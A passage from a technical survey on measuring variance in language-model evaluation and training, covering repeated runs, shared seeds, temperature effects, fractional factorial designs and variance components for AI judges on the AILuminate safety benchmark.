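In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both shares by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with each of two prompts. For the median model, the item's index was 0.74 and the seed's was 0.26. The models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repeats would narrow a confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

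When two models answer the same items, the items that are hard for both cancel out of the difference between their scores. Wang therefore computed the variance of the item-by-item difference for every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in total. The data included single answers to the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, taken from its leaderboard, and about 1,000 answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500.

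With only a few answers per item, the estimated data noise contains leftover prediction noise, just as the configuration averages above do. Wang corrects the estimate by subtracting this leftover noise. In a test with five answers per MATH500 question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

In these paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error due to the items was typically less than half of that due to the answers. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. If the output is the difference between the two models on one item, the item's first-order index is below 0.2 in the MATH500 case and about 0.03 in the other. The seed accounts for the rest, so averaging several answers per item makes such comparisons much more precise. Wang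 gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Zhou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Wang about repeats because they estimate one model's score on new problems, where repeats add little, while Wang makes comparisons on shared problems, where repeats add a lot. A screening study is closer to Wang's case, since Jansen's estimator compares two configurations of the same model.

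Wang also found that the total variance of a paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$ per item, where $p$ is the accuracy. This would follow if the chance of a correct answer varied across items according to a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, because half of a single model's variance would then come from the items and half from the answers. Under that assumption, running every configuration on the same items in the 300-item example would reduce the noise variance from 7 to 3.5. The inert input's apparent index would fall from 0.64 to 0.47, the same reduction as from doubling the number of runs, but without requiring any more runs. With the median shares that Zhou and colleagues measured, it would fall to about 0.31.

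The rule has exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which a model does little better than guessing. All of Wang's data come from answers scored right or wrong. Sharing items also limits the indices to those 300 items, and a template that matters on them may matter less on others.

### Shared seeds

Evaluators can also reuse the random seed, a technique known in simulation as common random numbers. If a row of $A$ and its hybrid use the same seed and the changed input has no effect, the model should give identical answers, so the difference contains no noise. This gives the total index with the seed held fixed, which includes any interaction between the input and the seed.

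Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested shared seeds for comparing models. Sharing seeds lowers the variance of the score difference by twice the covariance of the two scores. On three benchmarks, it reduced the samples needed to reach the same conclusion by up to 75%. Their proofs cover only single-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word), and with more than two possible answers, they also require the two models to be similar. The gain is probably smaller for long answers under different prompts, because once two answers diverge, the same random numbers no longer lead to the same words. Wang considers fixed seeds brittle for a similar reason.

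Using a single seed for all the items in a run can correlate their results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, explains that a random draw favoring the letter "B" favors it in every multiple-choice question whose answer letter comes at that step. Ali found no detectable correlation between questions in twelve runs where every answer had its own seed, but clear correlations when the questions shared a seed or a set of worked examples. These correlations can cancel in the overall score if the correct letters are well mixed. If they don't cancel, an average correlation of only 0.01 among 300 items makes the noise variance four times as large. A safer design gives each item its own seed and reuses that seed for the same item in every configuration.

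### Repeats or more configurations

With a fixed number of runs, each repeat means one fewer new configuration, but some repetition is worthwhile for screening. In the running example, an evaluator with 1,000 runs per matrix could run 1,000 rows once each or 100 rows ten times each. After the correction, the standard error for an inert input is about 0.1 in the first design and 0.03 in the second. For the input with an index of 0.5, it is about 0.1 in both. Repeats help most with weak inputs because Jansen's estimator squares the noise. Too many repeats leave too few rows to measure the influential inputs.

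*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies the same trade-off for first-order indices. A nested estimator uses $K$ values of an input and $N$ runs at each value. It overestimates the input's contribution $V$ by $(\mathrm{Var}(y) - V)/N$. This is the same inflation as before, except that the effects of the other inputs now count as noise too. To shrink this bias, $N$ has to grow with the total number of runs $T$, and the mean squared error then falls only in proportion to $T^{-2/3}$. Subtracting the variance among runs at the same input value, divided by $N$, removes the bias. $N$ can then stay small, and the error falls in proportion to $T^{-1}$.

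The same formulas apply to the variance of configuration means. With $D = 4$, a noise variance of 7, roughly normal scores and 1,000 runs in total, the uncorrected estimator does best with about 69 configurations of 14 or 15 runs each, and its typical error in estimating $D$ is 0.9. The corrected estimator does best with about 333 configurations of three runs each, which lowers the typical error to 0.5.

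Zhang and Chen also tested the jackknife, which corrects bias by recomputing the estimate with some runs left out. It removed the bias but kept the slower rate, because it estimated the overall mean from the same runs as everything else. Using a separate set of runs for the mean restored the faster rate. Latin hypercube designs can undo these corrections unless $N$ grows with the budget, so an evaluator who uses a correction should draw configurations independently.

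Zhou and colleagues derive how to split a budget between new items and repeated runs. If a new item costs $c_p$ and one answer costs $c_g$, the best number of runs per item on their benchmark is about $0.53\sqrt{c_p/c_g}$. When a new item costs as much as 100 answers, for example, each item should get about five runs. They argue that the main reason to repeat runs is to be able to measure the noise at all, for which two or three runs are enough.

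*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs on the same task to set the width of the confidence interval. With 1,100 answers per model configuration on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 31%.

### When repeats are not independent

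These calculations assume that repeats are independent, with a fixed chance of success for each item. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found more variation than this on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They start with a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. They then let that chance vary around its predicted value, with a smaller parameter $\kappa$ meaning more variation. This extension, the beta-binomial model, fit both benchmarks markedly better than the Rasch model. The agents' rankings hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

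*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, reports the same pattern. Its statistical model's predictions improved greatly when the model allowed for extra variation, but not when it allowed some flaws to separate strong systems from weak ones better than others.

In the beta-binomial model, two passes by the same agent on the same task have a correlation of $1/(\kappa + 1)$, and the variance of an average over $R$ passes is

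$$\frac{p(1-p)}{R}\left[1 + \frac{R-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

With $\kappa = 9$, for example, ten passes give only about as much information as five independent ones. The correlation could have two causes. An agent may be consistently better at a task than its overall ability predicts, which is an interaction between agent and task, not noise. Or passes run at the same time may share a fault, such as a temporarily broken tool. Repeats then reduce the noise less than $\sigma^2/R$ implies. An evaluator can't separate the two causes with the beta-binomial model, but could check for shared faults by spreading the repeats over several days.

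Repeating a small benchmark reduces uncertainty less than adding new problems would. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and one widely used index runs it ten times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes this practice and warns that treating the repeats as independent samples makes significance tests unreliable. If the score is about 70% and half the variance comes from differences between problems, a single run estimates performance on similar problems with a standard error of 8.4 points, and averaging ten runs reduces it only to 6.2.

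### Temperature zero

Run-to-run noise can persist even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. A server processes many requests together, and the exact numerical results can depend on which requests share a batch. A tiny difference is enough to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. Deterministic settings reduce speed by roughly a third, and commercial services don't guarantee them.

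When a model works as an agent, the noise can be as large at low temperatures as at normal ones, because an early difference affects every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent frameworks on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. The table shows the standard deviation of the score between runs, in percentage points.

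| Model | Framework | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the noise. Standard deviations from ten runs are imprecise, so the apparent increases may be due to chance. All runs used the same tasks, but a standard deviation of 1.5 points would still give an input with no effect an apparent total index of 0.36 if the configuration variance were 4.

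Setting the temperature to zero reduces run-to-run noise more for short answers than for long ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often AI judges changed their verdicts when asked again. Temperature zero reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Making a model fully deterministic could leave the total noise unchanged. *GYROval* cites a warning by the researcher Evan Miller that a lower temperature may only move variance from the answers to the items. Suppose the chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. The total variance is then 1/4, of which 1/12 is between items, and averaging repeated answers can remove the other 1/6. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the full 1/4 is between items and averaging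 repeats removes none of it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

A lower temperature can also change the expected score. In the nano-agent framework, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point at both temperatures.

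## Training hyperparameters, seeds and agent components: fractional designs

Training a model adds more uncertain inputs, and a training run usually costs far more than a benchmark run. Some inputs are random, such as the initial weights. Others are hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which developers choose before training. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, fitted a surrogate to the results of a finished hyperparameter search and decomposed its variance much as Sobol' did. This method is called functional ANOVA. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied how random choices in training and data sampling change benchmark results.

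Researchers can also plan the runs so that simple averages give the effect of each input. A few recent studies of language models and agents do this with designs standard in industrial experiments.

### Two-level designs and aliasing

A two-level factorial design gives every factor a low and a high value, coded −1 and +1, and runs all the combinations. The main effect of a factor is the average output at its high value minus the average at its low value. In a 16-run design, each main effect therefore compares the average of eight runs with the average of the other eight, whereas an elementary effect in the Morris method compares only two runs.

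Five factors have 32 combinations. A fractional design runs only some of them, and the price is aliasing, which means that two effects always change together and the data cannot separate them. In the two-by-two evaluation example, suppose the evaluator also wants to test two judges that in fact give identical scores. A full design would take eight runs. To save half of them, the evaluator uses the first judge when the template and few-shot codes have the same sign, and the second judge otherwise:

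| Template | Few-shot examples | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (+1) | Yes (+1) | First (+1) | 70 |
| First (+1) | No (−1) | Second (−1) | 58 |
| Second (−1) | Yes (+1) | Second (−1) | 54 |
| Second (−1) | No (−1) | First (+1) | 58 |

The first judge's scores average 64 and the second's 56. This 8-point difference comes from the interaction between template and examples, but it makes the judge appear to matter as much as the template.

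*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) uses a less risky fraction for five training hyperparameters, labeled A to E. The 16 runs cover every combination of A, B, C and D, and the code for E in each run is the product of the other four, E = ABCD. Multiplying both sides by E gives ABCDE = 1, because the square of any code is 1. Multiplying that by A gives A = BCDE, so the main effect of A is aliased with the interaction of the other four factors. In the same way, AB is aliased with CDE.

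The resolution of such a design is the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant across all runs. The judge example has resolution III, so main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are aliased with three-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions are aliased with each other. The pretraining design has resolution V, so main effects and two-factor interactions are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors. But estimating the mean, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions uses all 16 runs, so the researcher can estimate noise only by repeating runs.

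### From effects to Sobol indices

Like the polynomial for the two-by-two example, the output of a two-level design is a sum of coded terms:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j + \dots$$

If the high and low values are equally likely and the factors independent, each term again contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. A main effect is the change from −1 to +1, or $2\beta_i$, so its contribution is a quarter of the squared effect. The indices are

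$$S_i = \frac{\beta_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad S_i^{T} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} \sum_{u \ni i} \beta_u^2$$

where the sum covers every term that contains factor $i$.

With a fractional design, each estimated coefficient is the sum of the aliased ones, so the accuracy of the conversion depends on the higher-order interactions being small. Noise also inflates each squared coefficient by the coefficient's squared standard error, which the analyst should subtract.

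### A screen of small pretraining runs

Chavarro Polania trained small language models on one GPU for a fixed time and measured the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The first screens used one seed and training budgets of 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Chavarro Polania then repeated the 5- and 10-minute screens with five seeds per configuration, for 160 runs in total. The shares below are each factor's fraction of the main-effect variance.

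| Factor | Low and high values | Effect, 5 min | Share, 5 min | Effect, 10 min | Share, 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: layers | 6, 8 | +0.057 | 0.27 | +0.018 | 0.21 |
| B: width ratio | 48, 72 | +0.044 | 0.16 | +0.006 | 0.02 |
| C: learning rate | 0.03, 0.05 | −0.017 | 0.02 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| D: batch size (tokens) | 262,144, 524,288 | +0.082 | 0.55 | +0.035 | 0.76 |
| E: warmdown ratio | 0.25, 0.50 | +0.005 | 0.00 | −0.001 | 0.00 |

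Batch size, depth, width and learning rate had effects distinguishable from zero at both budgets, after correction for multiple tests. The warmdown ratio, the share of training during which the learning rate falls, did not. Its effect had been 0.045 in the two-minute screen with one seed, so single-seed screens may be misleading, although nobody repeated that screen with more seeds. The penalties for large batches and large models probably shrink with time because both allow fewer updates within a fixed budget, which matters less as training goes on.

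First-order indices are somewhat lower than these shares. Judging from the confidence intervals, main effects left roughly 23% of the variance unexplained at five minutes and 14% at ten, a mixture of interactions and seed noise. At five minutes, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.052 for the worst configuration and 0.003 for the second best, although the intervals were calculated as if it were the same for every configuration.

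To study interactions, Chavarro Polania fixed the batch size at its low value and ran all 16 combinations of the other four factors, twice at each budget. Main effects and two-factor interactions from this follow-up convert to the following indices:

| Factor | First-order, 5 min | Total, 5 min | First-order, 10 min | Total, 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Width ratio | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
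| Learning rate | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Warmdown ratio | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Chavarro Polania describes the interactions as real but secondary in size. For the width ratio at ten minutes, though, the interaction is larger than the main effect. The higher ratio raises the loss by 0.007 with eight layers but lowers it by 0.003 with six, so someone looking only at first-order indices might fix the ratio at its low value, which would be a mistake for six-layer models. A separate random search is consistent with this. The best configuration in each of its five batches had six layers and the small batch size, and four of the five had the higher width ratio.

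Part of this interaction comes from defining the factor as a ratio. The model's width is the number of layers times the ratio, rounded up to a multiple of 128. Raising the ratio therefore widens a six-layer model from 384 to 512 units, but an eight-layer model from 384 to 640. The interaction might have been smaller if the factor had been the width itself.

The follow-up could not measure any interaction with batch size, the most influential factor, because it held batch size constant. Comparing the two experiments suggests that such interactions are large. At five minutes, the effect of depth was 0.023 with the small batch but 0.057 averaged over both batch sizes, which implies about 0.091 with the large one. The interaction effect between depth and batch size (half the difference) is therefore 0.034, more than three times that between depth and width. This estimate is rough because the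 follow-up used a single fixed seed. The single seed also means that the follow-up's intervals are too narrow and that the warmdown ratio's index of 0.08 may not hold for other seeds.

In a further test with five seeds, six configurations and three budgets, the seed had a first-order index of 0.004. Even if all the unexplained variance came from interactions with the seed, its total index would be 0.016. But four of the six configurations were among the best and worst in the earlier screens, so the total variance is larger, and the seed's share of it smaller, than it would be among similar configurations.

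The time budget and the machine should also be treated as inputs. After an hour, the best of four selected configurations had eight layers and an intermediate width ratio of 64, so a developer who had fixed the depth at six after the ten-minute screen would have missed it. On a second machine with a different GPU, the same configuration ranked first again, but a control that had ranked last on the original machine ranked second.

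### Two seeds and five runs

A training seed may control several random choices at once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of models that differed only in the seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of ensembling. This raises the question of how much of the variance each causes alone and how much comes from their interaction.

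Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the training seed and the data order vary, 0.0076 when only the training seed varies, and 0.0072 when only the data order does. The variance that remains when everything else is fixed is the numerator of a total index, so the total indices are

$$\frac{0.0076^2}{0.0082^2} = 0.86, \qquad \frac{0.0072^2}{0.0082^2} = 0.77$$

With two inputs, the total indices sum to 1 plus the interaction's share of the variance. The interaction would therefore explain 63% of the variance, the training seed alone 23% and the data order alone 14%. That is plausible, since a new data order could affect each initialization differently.

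Five runs per condition are far too few to confirm the index of 0.86. If losses are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation of 0.0082 is 0.0049 to 0.0236, and the interval for the index runs from 0.09 to beyond the maximum of 1. Even if there were no interaction and each input caused half the variance, about 31% of experiments would give an index of 0.86 or more. Estimating the index to within about 20% would take roughly 460 runs per condition.

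A total index also requires an average over the fixed input, but this experiment holds that input at one value. Crossing four training seeds with four data orders would provide that average in 16 runs, one more than three sets of five. The first-order indices would still depend on only four values of each input.

### Components of an agent

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for simulators. The additions are retrieval, which searches the simulator's documentation; a validator, which the agent can use to check a file at any time; a stop hook, which checks the files when the agent tries to finish; and memory, which is a short cheat sheet in the system prompt.

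They ran eight of the 16 combinations, a resolution IV design, three times each on 17 tasks for the geophysics simulator GEOS. The output is the similarity to a correct file on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight averages give these effects:

| Component or interaction | Effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −0.037 | 0.77 |
| Validator | +0.011 | 0.07 |
| Memory | +0.008 | 0.04 |
| Stop hook | −0.008 | 0.03 |
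| Retrieval × stop hook, or validator × memory | −0.010 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval × validator, or stop hook × memory | +0.007 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval × memory, or stop hook × validator | +0.002 | 0.00 |

Each interaction row combines two aliased interactions, only one of which involves retrieval. Retrieval's total index is therefore 0.77 if the interactions without it account for all the rows, and 0.86 if the interactions with it do. Based on the variation between repeated runs, every effect has a standard error of about 0.009, so only retrieval, which lowered the scores, is distinguishable from noise. Ho and colleagues point out that the validator and the stop hook run the same check, so the validator's effect partly reflects what the hook does. More runs would not remove this overlap, because the check is built into both components.

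The results changed with the simulator. On OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics package, the stop hook raised the average score by 0.168 and accounted for 98% of the variance between the eight combinations, compared with 3% on GEOS. On the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS, retrieval and memory appeared to help most when the agent ran on a DeepSeek model. The OpenFOAM and LAMMPS studies used one run per combination, so they include no direct estimate of noise.

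The LAMMPS figures can't be converted to Sobol indices, because the study covered six combinations of components and every agent except the bare one had memory. The effect attributed to memory, 2.13 points on a ten-point scale, is the difference between the bare agent's score and the average score of the other five agents, each of which had memory and at least one other addition.

A full factorial design avoids aliasing, but without repeated runs it cannot separate noise from the highest-order interaction. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, ran all 144 combinations of six factors once each: the coding agent (Codex or Claude Code), the task, the target metric, the reasoning effort, the part of the data held out for testing, and the amount of training data. Four runs failed a validity check, all with the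 same task and metric. Repeats would have been slow and costly, since the most expensive run took more than 70 minutes and cost over $33.

Their main question was whether more reasoning effort improves performance. They tested whether effort changed the score for each combination of task and metric, and none of the four results was significant after correction for multiple tests. The test statistics imply a first-order index for effort of at most about 0.16 and 0.14 on the two prediction metrics, and 0.01 and 0.25 on the two simulation metrics. The total index is unknown because the regressions omit interactions between effort and the other factors, leaving them in the residual with the noise. If effort helped one agent and hurt the other, for example, this analysis could miss it.

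He and colleagues also combined quality and cost into one score with equal weights. This score fell as effort rose in all eight combinations of agent, task and metric, significantly in seven. The result follows largely from how the score is defined, since effort raised cost much more reliably than quality. A user who cared little about cost would give it less weight and might reach the opposite conclusion.

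In a pipeline of several models, a factorial design can also show which role matters most. *EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) used three models in sequence to propose research ideas in Earth science. One model filtered pairs of NASA datasets, another generated a hypothesis from each pair, and a third judged the hypotheses. Each role went to either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge scored every hypothesis with and without a description of the datasets, producing 640 judgments of 160 hypotheses.

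The judge's identity explained 25.1% of the variance in importance scores, while the filter and the generator together explained 0.34%. For tractability (how ready an idea is to be carried out), the dataset description explained the most variance, at 15.8%. Because the design is balanced, these shares are first-order indices. Ghazanfari and colleagues reported no shares for interactions, so the total indices are unknown. The interaction between generator and judge is the most interesting omission, because it would show whether a model favors its own hypotheses.

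They conclude that absolute scores depend on the judge but that the ranking of hypotheses is stable, because the scores of 159 of the 160 hypotheses changed by at most two points between judging conditions. This is weak evidence, since the scale only runs from 1 to 5. Without the dataset descriptions, the two judges' importance scores correlated at only 0.35, so they often disagreed about which hypotheses were important, and a second judge could well change the selection.

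These indices apply to the scores of individual hypotheses. Averaging over a set of 40 removes most of the variation between hypotheses. If that variation made up all the variance in importance scores not due to the judge, the judge's share would rise from 25% to about 92%.

### More factors than runs

An agent or a training pipeline can easily have 80 settings. A design is supersaturated if it has too few runs to estimate the mean and all the main effects without further assumptions. With 80 factors and 40 runs, the Welch bound implies that at least one pair of factors has an absolute correlation of 0.11 or more, so some aliasing is unavoidable.

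Such designs work only if few factors matter. In *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026) add runs in small rounds. After each round they fit a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, then keep the strongest factors and drop the weakest. In one simulated example with 80 candidates and five active factors, they identified two active factors and eliminated 64 inactive ones after the first 40 runs. They identified another two after seven more runs and the last after two more, for a total of 49 runs.

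On average, the sequential method made fewer false selections than a single lasso fit to the same number of runs, but it missed more active factors. With 80 candidates and strong effects, it wrongly selected 2% of the inactive factors, compared with 20% for the single fit, and missed 14% of the active ones, compared with 3%. With weaker effects, it missed 43% of the active factors. Han and colleagues prefer few false selections because they plan a detailed follow-up whose size grows quickly with the number of factors. For factor fixing, missing an active factor is worse than keeping an unnecessary one, because it biases every later result instead of just adding some runs.

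The method also becomes less accurate as the number of active factors grows. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect selection, fell from 0.79 with five active factors to 0.52 with twelve. It selected about six factors on average in both cases, so with twelve active factors it missed at least half on average. Han and colleagues also tested a borehole model, adding 72 inactive inputs to its eight original ones. They found four of the eight in at least 90% of trials and another in 43%. The other three were selected about as rarely as the inactive inputs.

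*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) builds sparsity into a prior under which each factor has some probability of being active, and inactive factors have effects close to zero. A neural network trained on simulated experiments chooses each new run based on the results so far. The analyst gets a probability that each factor is active and a credible interval for the size of its effect. In simulations, the method matched or outperformed the best non-adaptive Bayesian alternative. Its gains were largest when there were few runs relative to the number of factors.

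Those probabilities depend on a linear model with normally distributed noise and no interactions among three or more factors. The model also assumes strong heredity, meaning two factors can interact only if each has an active main effect. This greatly reduces the number of possibilities but rules out pairs of settings that matter only in combination. Han and colleagues face a similar problem because their default lasso includes only main effects and fails when interactions dominate. They suggest replacing it with a measure that can detect other kinds of dependence. An evaluator who suspects that two components work only together can also combine them into a single factor that turns both on or off.

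## Judges, prompts and items in a safety benchmark

Fractional designs save runs when each run is expensive, but a judge's verdict on a finished answer costs only a fraction of a cent, so an evaluator can test every combination. Solomon Messing did so for a safety benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, collecting 50,760 verdicts. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 44% of the variance of a single verdict, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The inputs ranked differently for the benchmark's average score.

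### The experiment and its statistical model

The benchmark, AILuminate, tests whether a model gives unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Its publisher, the non-profit MLCommons, also paid Messing's salary for the work. Messing took 36 of its prompts, collected answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and dropped three refusals. This left 141 items, each a prompt paired with one answer. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labeled every item safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

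"Prompt" here means the instructions to the judge. The tested models' answers are fixed and only the judging varies, so the data contain no run-to-run noise from those models. MLCommons grades AILuminate with its own evaluators rather than these three judges, so the results don't measure the reliability of its published grades.

Let $y$ be 1 for a "safe" verdict and 0 otherwise. Messing models the verdict on item $i$ with prompt $v$, temperature $h$, judge $m$ and repeat $r$ as

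$$y_{ivhm}^{(r)} = \mu + a_i + p_v + t_h + j_m + (ap)_{iv} + (at)_{ih} + (pt)_{vh} + (aj)_{im} + (pj)_{vm} + \epsilon_{ivhm} + \rho_{ivhm}^{(r)}$$

The first five terms are the overall mean and the separate effects of the item, prompt, temperature and judge. The bracketed terms are two-way interactions. For example, $(aj)_{im}$ is positive if judge $m$ is more lenient on item $i$ than expected from the judge's general leniency and the item's general safety. The term $\epsilon$ covers higher-order interactions, and $\rho$ is the noise between repeats.

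This is a mixed model, with random effects for items and prompts and fixed effects for temperature and judge. For each random effect, the model estimates the variance of the population it comes from. The contribution of a fixed effect is the variance of the estimated effects across the levels tested.

The approach comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement. When several teachers grade the same essays, for instance, the theory separates the variance in grades due to the essays, the teachers, and particular teachers' reactions to particular essays. A generalizability study estimates these variance components from a crossed experiment. A decision study uses them to project the error of designs nobody has run, such as one with twice as many teachers. Messing replaces the essays with benchmark items and the teachers with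 AI judges, and adds prompts and temperatures.

### From variance components to Sobol indices

Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, explains that Sobol indices are sums of variance components. For the judge, with $I$, $P$ and $J$ standing for item, prompt and judge,

$$S_J = \frac{\sigma^2_J}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad S_J^{T} = \frac{\sigma^2_J + \sigma^2_{IJ} + \sigma^2_{PJ}}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

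For a single safety verdict, the item-by-judge interaction accounts for 44% of the variance, repeat noise and higher-order interactions together for 28%, items for 22%, and the item-by-prompt interaction for 4%. The judge's own effect and the prompt-by-judge interaction account for about 1% each. The judge therefore has a first-order index of only 0.01 but a total index of 0.46. The three judges label similar shares of the items safe but disagree about which ones, so an evaluator who compared only their average safe rates would think them nearly interchangeable.

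These total indices could be too low because the 28% may include three-way interactions involving the judge. Messing found such interactions statistically significant but too small to matter, so most of the 28% is probably noise.

The conversion also depends on whether the three judges are treated as a sample from a large population or as the only judges anyone would use. The mixed model assumes a large population, so its item-by-judge effects are independent draws. If the three are instead the only judges, each equally likely, the Sobol decomposition requires an item's interaction effects to average zero across them, which moves a third of the interaction variance to the item's own effect. With the same verdicts, the item's first-order index rises from 0.22 to about 0.36, and the judge's total index falls from 0.46 to about 0.31.

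Owen says that analysts of physical experiments often want the individual variance components, while analysts of computer models mostly want sums of them, such as the total indices. With four inputs and 1,000 rows, Jansen's estimator would give all the total indices in 5,000 calls, a tenth of Messing's number. But the total indices are not enough to project the error of another design, because each component shrinks at a different rate.

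### One verdict or the benchmark average

Most users of a benchmark care about the average score. Suppose a design has $N$ items, $V$ prompts, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats, all crossed, at one temperature. An average over $N$ independent item effects has variance $\sigma^2_I/N$. The design contains $NM$ different pairs of item and judge, so the interaction contributes $\sigma^2_{IJ}/(NM)$. Applying the same reasoning to every term gives the projection formula:

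$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_{IT}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{PT}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_J}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IP}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IJ}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PJ}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\epsilon}}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\rho}}{NVMR}$$

Here $T$ is temperature. Every component that involves items is divided by at least $N = 141$. The judge component is divided only by the number of judges, and the prompt-by-judge component only by the number of prompts times the number of judges.

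| Source of variance | One verdict | Benchmark average, one judge and one prompt | Benchmark average, three judges and five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1% | 30% | 44% |
| Prompt × judge | 1% | 43% | 12% |
| Item × judge | 44% | 12% | 17% |
| Items | 22% | 6% | 26% |
| Item × prompt | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Noise and higher-order interactions | 28% | 8% | under 1% |

The last column is based on Messing's published shares for the full design. Solving the formula from these shares gives the two small components in the first column, and applying the formula to the components gives the middle column. As a check, the same components imply that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, as Messing reports. The judge and prompt-by-judge components are rough estimates because there are only three judges and five prompts.

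The components in the first two columns convert to the following indices:

| Input | First-order, one verdict | Total, one verdict | First-order, average | Total, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Judge | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Prompt | below 0.01 | 0.05 | below 0.01 | 0.44 |

The items matter most for a single verdict and the prompt hardly matters, whereas the judge matters most for the benchmark average and the prompt comes second. An evaluator who screened single verdicts with a cutoff of 0.10 would fix the prompt. By the theorem on fixing inputs, fixing it at a randomly chosen wording would produce an average error of 10% of the variance for a single verdict, but 88% for the benchmark average. The prompt matters because a rewording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. These changes nearly cancel when averaged over judges, but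 they still affect the results of an evaluator who uses only one judge.

The average safe rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with one judge and one prompt, and about 2 points with three of each. Adding items helps much less. With one judge and one prompt, even an unlimited number of items would leave a standard error of about 3 points.

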